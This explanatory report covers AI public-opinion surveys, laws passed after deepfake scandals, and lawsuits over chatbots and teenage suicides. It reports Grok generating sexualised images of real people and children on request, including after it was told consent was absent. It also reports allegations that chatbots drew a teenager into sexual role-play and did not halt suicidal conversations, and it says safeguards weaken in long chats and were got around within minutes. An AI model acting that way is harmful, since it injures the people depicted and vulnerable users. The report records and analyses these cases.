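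Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, analysed about 3 million posts from January 2019 to late March 2023. Interest in AI grew dramatically after ChatGPT appeared, and early posts about generative AI were generally positive, except those by illustrators. But people who post about a new tool are often the ones who like it, so the tone of their posts is a poor guide to national opinion.

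A Swiss study, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), compares opinion before and after the launch more fully. It surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 others in July and August 2023. Both samples matched the Swiss population on age, gender and language region. Respondents read the same short definition of AI, which mentioned voice assistants and self-driving cars, and then judged the use of AI in seven kinds of decision.

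| Response | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 | Change | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is "not acceptable at all" | 23% | 30% | +7 points | 0.16 |
| Humans alone should decide | 18% | 26% | +8 points | 0.19 |

Cohen's *h* is a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, calculated here from the rounded percentages. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The changes are still larger than sampling error would normally produce, which is at most about 3 points for a single yes-or-no question with samples of this size. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios, and gaps by education, gender and language region widened.

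Acceptance fell over a period that included ChatGPT's launch, but the study cannot show that ChatGPT caused the drop. Everyone in Switzerland lived through the same 17 months, so there was no comparison group, and no earlier survey shows whether acceptance was already falling before 2022. The researchers asked about familiarity with ChatGPT only in the second survey, and they questioned different people each time, so they could not test whether acceptance fell most among those who had tried it. AI's share of Swiss news also tripled, so news coverage may have mattered as much as the technology.

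The second Swiss survey ran during the same weeks as Pew's summer 2023 survey, and both found the public more negative than in 2022. This makes it less likely that Pew's result had a purely American cause. But the Swiss study ended with that survey, so only the American series shows that the change lasted.

### Surveys during an incident

The surveys above are mostly a year or more apart, so they could have missed a reaction that lasted a few weeks. The unexpected-event design could detect such a reaction, but it needs results by date of interview, which pollsters rarely publish for AI questions. A few surveys in 2026 are the next best evidence.

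In September 2026, warnings about "rogue" AI agents, which act on their own outside human control, were prominent in the news, and leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, little changed from 55 per cent in March.

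A national poll of ordinary size would have detected a 9-point rise in this measure due to the warnings, but it could have missed a rise of 3 or 4 points. The warnings may also have changed opinion about extinction without affecting views of AI in daily life, and Quinnipiac's March release gives no earlier figure for the question on human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a single poll cannot show whether the warnings caused that worry.

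The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed the same 1,241 adults in February–March and again in June–July 2026. That spring, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and attacks on Sam Altman's house and an Indianapolis councilman's home made news.

| Opinion | Feb–Mar 2026 | Jun–Jul 2026 | Average change within individuals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3) |
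| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 points (+9.0 to +16.1) |

The percentages describe each wave's full sample, so changes between waves differ slightly from the changes within individuals. General pessimism about AI did not detectably change, and a lasting increase of more than about 2 points is unlikely. A short-lived reaction is still possible, because a 6-point rise in mid-April with a half-life of 30 days would have shrunk to about 1 point by the beginning of July.

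Individual answers changed more between the two waves than the totals did. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on local data centres. Some people changed their minds, and others probably gave a different answer to a question they had never thought much about. Such loosely held answers could easily shift after a dramatic news story and then shift back.

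The Annenberg survey's design could also be useful for measuring the effects of future incidents. Its summer wave had two separate groups, one interviewed from 16 to 28 June and the other from 7 to 19 July. If a major incident had happened between those periods, researchers could have compared opinion before and after it, although with about 650 people in each group they could have detected only differences of around 7 points or more.

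### Gun laws and nuclear power

Changes in opinion are easier to track after mass shootings, because Gallup has asked the same question about gun laws for decades. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, support for stricter laws on gun sales rose sharply, then fell most of the way back within months. The same thing happened after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012.

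| Want stricter laws on gun sales | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook | 43% (October 2011) | 58% (December 2012) | 49% (October 2013) |
| Uvalde | 52% (October 2021) | 66% (June 2022) | 57% (October 2022), 56% (October 2023) |

The Uvalde figures fit the two-part model well. If the permanent part was 4 points, the temporary part fell from 10 points in June to 1 point in October, which implies a half-life of about five weeks. If the permanent part was only 2 points, the half-life was about two months. Sampling error makes both estimates rough, and the baseline was measured seven months before the shooting, so other events may have contributed to the change. Even so, the effect measured in June was about three times as large as the one that remained a year later.

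The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 also produced an immediate reaction in Switzerland. For *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2013), Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed the same 790 Swiss people five months before the accident and directly after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust both fell. In the United States, Gallup found 57 per cent in favour of nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. These results show how surveys conducted immediately after an accident and a year later can support opposite conclusions about it, but they come from different countries, so they do not prove that the Swiss reaction faded.

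These cases are imperfect guides to AI. Most Americans had held opinions on guns for years before Uvalde, and party positions were well known. In early 2023 many people had only just begun to think about AI, so new information could have changed their opinions more and for longer. But few viral AI incidents have been as shocking as the murder of schoolchildren, so the temporary rise in concern after a chatbot misbehaves will probably be smaller than the rise in support for gun control after a mass shooting.

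### Three explanations for the trend

One explanation is that reactions to AI incidents fade. This fits what happened after mass shootings, and the AI surveys do not contradict it, because yearly polls would miss most reactions that halve every month or two. Pew's June 2025 survey came just before Grok's posts about Hitler, and its next survey was a year later. But fading reactions cannot explain why the 2023 increase in concern was still there in 2026. Gallup's drop from 40 to 31 per cent could mean that the 2023 alarm partly faded, but Gallup has no earlier figure to show that 40 per cent was unusually high.

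The effects of individual incidents do not seem to add up to a large, lasting rise in concern. Pew found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same as in August 2023, although seven of the best-known episodes, from the Westfield fake nudes to Claude Mythos Preview, took place between the two surveys. If each had permanently added 3 points, the figure would have reached 73 per cent. Given a margin of error of about 2 points for the comparison, the average lasting effect was probably no more than 0.3 points per episode, unless something else was reducing concern at the same time.

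Useful experience with AI could have done that. In the Annenberg survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. Heavy users may have viewed AI more favourably before they began using it, so the gap does not show how much using AI changes people's minds.

The remaining explanation is that opinion follows a steady trend driven by growing use of AI, fear for jobs and anger about data centres. Pew's national figures do not look like a steady trend, since almost all of the rise happened within eight months. But in the AIMS survey, support for banning sentient AI rose at a fairly even pace. Concern among young adults has also risen fairly evenly in Pew's more recent surveys, from 39 per cent in 2024 to 47 and then 55 per cent.

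Expected job losses are a plausible reason for the change among young people. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 to 73 per cent between 2024 and 2026. But expectations about jobs do not always move with general concern. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69 to 72 per cent over the same two years, while the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56 to 47 per cent.

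Young adults do not seem to be the age group most worried about losing their current jobs. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 29 per cent of under-30s worried that they could lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI, compared with 44 per cent of people aged 30 to 49. If worries about jobs explain the change in young adults' opinions, those worries are probably about the careers they hope to have.

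Data centres have become much less popular, but that has not yet made people more negative about AI in general. Opposition to local data centres rose among both Democrats and Republicans in the Annenberg panel, while the same people became no more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. In a Gallup poll, 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). This opposition may have more to do with electricity bills, water and noise than with chatbots.

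The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Opinion had one large, lasting shift in the first half of 2023, when many people were first encountering the technology, and surveys cannot separate the effects of Bing, the warnings and people's own use. Individual incidents since then have had little visible effect on national averages. Pessimism has recently grown most among young adults, and their fears about future work are a more likely cause than any single scandal.

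### Whether salience rose too

Concern about AI has become common, but few people treat it as a priority. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. The category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", stayed below half a per cent in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1 per cent (Gallup, 2026). The April interviews ran from the 1st to the 15th, which included the days around the attack on Altman's house, but the increase amounts to a handful of people and could easily be chance. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows no reading above 1 per cent for the category through September, the month of the warnings about rogue agents.

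Answers to the question can shift quickly after a sudden event. The share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from less than half a per cent in February 2026 to 5 per cent in March and 8 per cent in April, then fell to 5 per cent in May, 4 per cent in June and 3 per cent in July. No AI incident that year had a comparable effect on the answers.

Naming the country's most important problem is a demanding test, however, because someone can think about AI every day and still answer "inflation". Gallup may also record worries about AI under other headings, such as unemployment, but unemployment and jobs together never exceeded 3 per cent between January and July. A less demanding measure, from the Annenberg survey, did not rise during the spring either. The share who had heard, read or seen a lot or a great deal about AI was 45 per cent in February–March and 43 per cent in June–July.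 When the AP-NORC poll asked directly, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

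## Why deepfake scandals often turn into law

Few people name AI as their country's most important problem, but politicians have often acted within weeks of a deepfake scandal. Since 2023, such scandals have contributed to tougher penalties in South Korea, a requirement that American websites remove fake nudes, and a European ban on "nudifiers", tools that turn ordinary photographs into nude images. Pew's measure of general concern about AI hardly changed over the same period.

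For each of four episodes, the table shows the number of days from the first major news report to the first change in the law or in how a regulator applied it. The Swift images led to no new federal law, so their row shows the number of days to the first bill.

| Episode | First major report | First legal result | Days | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden robocall | 22 January 2024 | US regulator applies a robocall law to AI voices, 8 February 2024 | 17 | The law, passed in 1991 |
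| Taylor Swift images | 25 January 2024 | Senators introduce a bill, 30 January 2024 | 5 | A related House bill from 2023 |
| South Korean schools and Telegram | 22 August 2024 | National Assembly toughens penalties, 26 September 2024 | 35 | An offence created in 2020 |
| Grok "undressing" | 3 January 2026 | UK offence of creating intimate deepfakes takes effect, 6 February 2026 | 34 | The offence, passed in June 2025 |

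Four famous cases cannot show how often deepfake scandals lead to law. They do show how much of each legal response was new.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. NBC News reported the calls the next day, and the state's attorney general announced an investigation. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers need people's consent before using one.

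The FCC could act in 17 days because it was only interpreting an existing law. It had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, so the scandal probably sped up a decision that was already likely. Punishing the person responsible proved harder. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls, and the FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

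### The Taylor Swift images

Three days after the robocall, sexually explicit AI images of Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for her name for about two days. On 30 January two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue in federal court.

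Members of Congress were working on intimate deepfakes before the Swift scandal. A House bill against them dated from May 2023, and its sponsors reintroduced it after the Westfield case, a week before the Swift images appeared. The DEFIANCE Act also extended the right to sue over real intimate images, which a 2022 law had created. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA) says it worked with victims and Congress on the act's draft, which suggests that at least some of the work came before the scandal.

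The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it, according to the news site California Insider. Supporters reintroduced it in May 2025, and it was still before Congress when the Grok scandal broke.

### South Korea's schools and Telegram

On 22 August 2024, the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh reported on a Telegram channel with about 220,000 members where users could turn a photograph of a woman into a fake nude. Other groups sorted their victims by school or university. Lists of affected schools circulated online, and students checked whether theirs were included. President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a crackdown on 27 August, and police began one the next day.

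Five weeks after the Hankyoreh report, the National Assembly voted to make buying, keeping or watching sexual deepfakes a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the maker had intended to distribute the images. The changes took effect on 16 October, 55 days after the report.

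South Korea first outlawed making sexual deepfakes in 2020, after a scandal over sexual abuse on Telegram. After the 2024 scandal, lawmakers widened this offence, which police and courts already knew. They had to agree on what to add, but did not have to argue about whether making sexual deepfakes should be a crime.

### Grok, January 2026

In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photos by asking Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. Elon Musk, who owns X and Grok's developer, xAI, added to the attention by asking for a bikini image of himself and calling it "perfect", according to the technology blog Techdirt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

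Most of the responses below come from *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026), which recorded official statements until 16 January.

| January 2026 | Response | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paris prosecutors say they will investigate | Searched X's Paris offices in February |
| 8 | European Commission orders X to keep all internal documents about Grok | Opened a formal investigation on 26 January; undecided in early December |
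| 9 | X limits image requests to Grok on the site to paying users | Wider restrictions five days later |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | Restored access on conditions on 1 February |
| 11 | Malaysia restricts Grok | Restored access on 23 January |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, investigates X | Deciding whether X broke the law in October |
| 13 | US Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act | No House vote by 17 November |
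| 14 | California's attorney general investigates xAI; X stops Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing | California sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |

X's first restriction drew more criticism than relief. People could still make the images without paying in the separate Grok app, and the British government complained that X had turned an unlawful service into a premium one. The restriction of 14 January also covered paying users. It followed a week in which two countries cut off access and Ofcom warned of a fine or a ban. X was probably responding to that pressure, but public opinion was also going against it, and no one outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

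The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters later found that Grok would still produce sexualised images when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom also found that people who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and the company changed its systems. By 14 October, 275 days after opening the case, Ofcom had narrowed its investigation to illegal content and complaints and had begun to decide whether X had broken the law.

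The European Commission was still investigating X in early December under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came much faster but lasted only 22 and 12 days, respectively. None of these actions required a new law.

### What Grok added to the law

In Britain, ministers brought forward the start date of an offence that Parliament had already created. Sharing intimate deepfakes had been a crime since January 2024, and Parliament outlawed creating them in June 2025, but the ban on creating them did not take effect until 6 February 2026. On 18 December 2025, before the Grok story became international news, ministers had also announced a plan to ban nudification tools. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

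The EU's ban on nudifiers is the clearest case of a new law following the Grok scandal. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, largely to simplify and delay some of its rules, but the proposal contained no such ban. In Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's work on the amendments, said he had made sure they covered the issue. Parliament approved them in June, and the ban applied from 2 December, 333 days after the Reuters report.

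Even here, negotiators could use a bill that was already in progress, which political scientists call a policy window. A separate proposal would probably have taken much longer. Campaigners and researchers had also complained about nudifiers for years, so the scandal mainly added urgency to an existing idea.

The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously on 13 January, and Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) presented the vote as a response to the uproar over Grok. But the Senate had already passed the same bill without objection in 2024, so the uproar probably doesn't explain why senators supported it, though it may explain why they voted that week.

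In these cases, officials got results fastest when they could interpret, enforce or slightly extend an existing law. The EU's new ban took 11 months, even though a bill was already available. The Take It Down Act, which was prompted by deepfakes of teenagers rather than of a celebrity, took 19 months.

### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make fake nudes of her and her friends and shared them on Snapchat. The Westfield girls learned of the images of themselves the same month. Berry's family tried for about nine months to get Snapchat to take the pictures down, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

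Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, too late for the House to act before the session ended. They reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it in February. Melania Trump campaigned for it in March, with Berry and Francesca Mani, one of the Westfield students, beside her. The House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May.

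The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule they had a year to prepare for.

The Grok scandal fell within that year. Cruz called the images a clear violation of his law, but in January 2026 only the criminal offence was in force. The act was written for an earlier scandal and covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, so it leaves out many pictures of people in bikinis, however humiliating.

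The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces it, sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain if a platform missed the deadline.

### Was the act already seen as wrong?

The public already condemned sexual deepfakes before 2024. In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace reported that Americans overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for making pornographic deepfakes of people without consent. Labelling the video as fake made little difference, though labels on other deepfakes made people much less likely to see them as wrong.

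*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, including South Korea and the United States. Respondents generally considered such images harmful, although many knew little about them.

But most Americans also support rules on political deepfakes. In a 2019 Pew survey, 77 per cent wanted restrictions on altered videos and images intended to mislead. In an AP-NORC poll in autumn 2023, about two-thirds favoured a federal ban on false or misleading AI images in political advertisements. Majority support therefore cannot explain why laws on sexual deepfakes are stronger than laws on political ones.

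People's response to labels offers a better explanation. If a fake nude is wrong even when everyone knows it is fake, lawmakers can ban it whether or not it deceived anyone. Fake political videos are wrong mainly when they mislead, so a law against them must distinguish deception from satire, exaggeration and ordinary campaigning.

Because most people already condemned sexual deepfakes, a scandal could change policy without changing opinion, as probably happened after the Westfield case.

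### Why one bill passed and another stalled

Four bills put to the same Congress allow a rough test of the other explanations.

| Federal bill | Who could be liable | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images; platforms that fail to remove them | Law since May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | People who make, share or solicit sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate in 2024 and 2026; no House vote |
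| NO FAKES Act | People and companies that make or host unauthorised copies of someone's voice or likeness | Introduced in 2024, 2025 and 2026; not passed |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | People and groups that distribute deceptive AI content about federal candidates | Left a Senate committee in 2024; no vote in either chamber that session |

All four had sponsors from both parties. Cross-party support may be necessary in a closely divided Congress, but it was clearly not enough.

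A narrow remedy was not enough to make a bill law either. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page on a site that tracks politicians' positions, explains that victims could claim $150,000 in damages, or $250,000 if the deepfake was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They would have ten years to sue, and would have to show that the person responsible knew they had not consented or recklessly ignored the question. The bill would create no liability for platforms, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. The Take It Down Act became law even though it places duties on thousands of websites.

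The NO FAKES Act's failure to pass fits the idea that narrow remedies become law more easily. The bill would give everyone a property right in their voice and appearance, which affects films, music, advertising and parody as well as abuse. Such breadth probably slows a bill because more industries have something to negotiate about. In *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the law firm Manatt thought the 2026 version might have the strongest chance so far because it had gained supporters in media and technology.

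Identifiable victims helped keep bills in the news. Berry, Mani and Paris Hilton could all tell members of Congress what had happened to them. Hilton says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online. She appeared at the Capitol to support the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026 and again in November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the Democrat who sponsors the bill in the House, has also been a target of sexual deepfakes. Victims with unusual access to Congress therefore supported both the bill that passed and the DEFIANCE Act, which stalled.

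The Take It Down Act became law despite facing more organised opposition than the DEFIANCE Act, which has stalled. Civil liberties groups fought the Take It Down Act's removal rules, while Meta and Snap supported the bill. In its appeal *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future praises the stalled bill as specific enough to protect online speech. No powerful industry was determined to stop either bill, which may explain why both got further than most proposals to regulate AI.

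The results most likely differed because of who controlled the House's schedule. Sources cited in Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill* (2026) said House Republican leaders were holding back the DEFIANCE Act to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible run for president. *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026) reports a similar explanation from Ocasio-Cortez. Neither the unnamed sources nor Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsored the bill, are neutral. But a dispute over the bill's content is less likely, because the Senate passed it unanimously and it had a Republican co-sponsor, Laurel Lee of Florida, who stood with Ocasio-Cortez at a press conference in January. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, had the support of the president's wife and a Republican sponsor who chaired a Senate committee.

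If the House does not vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, almost three years after the Swift images, supporters will have to start again.

### Election deepfakes

Five states had laws on election deepfakes when the robocall went out. By January 2026, 28 states required disclaimers on AI-generated political advertisements, according to *DEFIANCE Act*, a legal information page from Recording Law. The robocall was not the only cause of these new laws, since ChatGPT and the approaching presidential election had already made legislators worry about fakes.

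Much less happened at the federal level. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write a new rule on AI, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied. The FCC's ruling covers only telephone calls, not video advertisements.

Advertisers then spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90 per cent of the ads. The comparison implies a 2024 total of less than $63,000, which is so small for a presidential year that researchers may have missed some earlier ads. But missed ads alone can't explain such a large increase.

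The $187 million covers ads that used AI in place of stock footage as well as deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, so it is not a measure of deception. Fortune reported in October that more than 70 per cent of 220 videos found by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, did not disclose their use of AI. Some of those may have been legal, because state rules differ and many apply only to deceptive content or to the weeks before an election.

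Politicians may be both victims and users of deepfake technology. No party campaigns with fake nudes, but both parties can benefit from cheap AI-generated video. A legislator who votes for a strict ban on AI in advertising also limits their own next campaign.

Courts have been a larger obstacle. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes after Musk shared an altered video of Kamala Harris. The video's maker called it a parody and sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law about two weeks later, and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of speech. The judge also struck down a related California law that required platforms to block some election deepfakes.

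### Free-speech objections

The First Amendment also limits laws on sexual deepfakes, though less severely. Critics of the Take It Down Act, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete images before checking whether a request is genuine. The act has no specific penalty for false requests and gives people whose posts are removed no right of appeal. Trump added to the concern in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

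Supporters reply that a request must identify the image and include a signed statement that the person depicted did not consent. The law also covers only intimate images, so it gives politicians no basis for having ordinary criticism removed. These limits resolve the concern about direct censorship, but a cautious platform may still remove lawful material, particularly since the act protects platforms that delete images in good faith. The act does not require platforms to publish data on wrongful removals, and without that data no one can show how common they are.

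Banning a tool requires defining it, which is hard when the software that can undress a person in a photo can also edit a swimwear catalogue. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, condemned such apps and criticised Grok, but thought the law covered far too much and was probably unconstitutional.

The EU tried to deal with this by banning systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) lists training a model to refuse, classifying content and detecting abuse among the measures the rules call for. The exception lets general image editors stay on the market, but regulators must judge whether each system's safeguards are good enough.

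### Enforcement

Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a colleague, Benjamin Shultz, uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman who does not exist. Eight sites started to undress her without payment, and six showed a nude image for free. The sites' main safeguard was asking users to confirm that they had consent.

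The test harmed no one, but it cannot prove that the sites were breaking the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and this woman was not one. A site could in theory recognise real faces and refuse them. Mantzarlis argues that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process images or legal permission to test them with photographs donated by volunteers.

A first-day test is also weak evidence of how well the ban will work after a year. The Commission can put pressure on the companies that nudifiers depend on. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that it has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent their services from spreading these apps. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, so some details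 remain open.

Large fines matter less to a website with no staff or money in the country that imposes them. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's online safety director, Griffiths (2026), warned that collecting fines from overseas sites with no British assets can be particularly difficult. Ofcom can ask a court to order a site blocked, but only while the site is still breaking the rules, so an operator can avoid an order by closing the site or blocking British visitors, then reopen later. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for orders in advance and extending orders to cover copies of a blocked site.

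A right to sue has a similar weakness. It helps only victims who can identify the person responsible, and a teenager who made fake nudes of classmates is unlikely to be able to pay $150,000 in damages.

Criminal law can reach individuals more easily. South Korean police caught 963 people for sexual deepfake offences between late August 2024 and the end of March 2025, and about 70 per cent of them were teenagers. Police could find offenders even when the images had spread on an encrypted messaging service, but the figure does not show that the tougher law deterred anyone. Umbach and colleagues found that people in countries with specific laws against such images still reported making them or being victims of them. The study had no earlier surveys for comparison, so it could not show whether the rates would have been higher without the laws.

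Some critics think governments should have enforced existing rules before writing new ones. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that the act required X to assess the risks of its services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people.

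This argument is strong for X but weaker for the nudifier websites, because the duty to assess such risks applies only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Visits to the ten sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz tested totaled about a seventh of that number, so the older law would largely not have covered them.

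## How lawsuits and hearings keep chatbot harms in view

News about the Bing chatbot faded within weeks, but stories about chatbots and young people's deaths have kept returning for more than two years, partly because families sued. A lawsuit gives reporters a series of events to cover, from the first filing to the ruling or settlement, and hearings and investigations add more. Attention can therefore peak repeatedly, whereas Downs's issue-attention cycle has one main rise and fall.

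Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app maker's summary of court records, that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. Most of the families' claims about the chatbots' role in these deaths are still unproven.

### The suit against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on Character.AI. On 22 October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told senators that the characters had drawn her son into sexual role-play and that the app had no way to alert an adult when he mentioned suicidal thoughts.

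Character.AI announced new safety features as the suit became public. In December 2024, days after two Texas parents also sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law. On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. She treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design, such as missing age checks, rather than from ideas expressed in it. She also wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

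*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Character.AI planned to develop that argument by comparing its chatbots to video game characters, according to the legal news service MLex. The plaintiffs wanted to ask executives what they had known about the risks and when.

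The parties agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle without a trial, and Garcia formally ended her suit on 15 October. Moen notes that the terms are not on the docket. Her case was part of a wider settlement with many families, so the question of whether chatbot output is speech remains open.

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, three days before Garcia's suit ended. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, because the company also had serious revenue problems (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

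### The Raine suit and other cases against OpenAI

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their allegation that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations but did not stop Adam's. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Matthew Raine (2025) told senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as his son had.

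OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that Microsoft had also found in Bing's chatbot. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) cited a Washington Post columnist who had got around the controls within minutes. Raine had also asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son used, if the company could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but said this was because few people still chose it.

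More families sued. On 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 cases from across California, including the Raines', and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still learning whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

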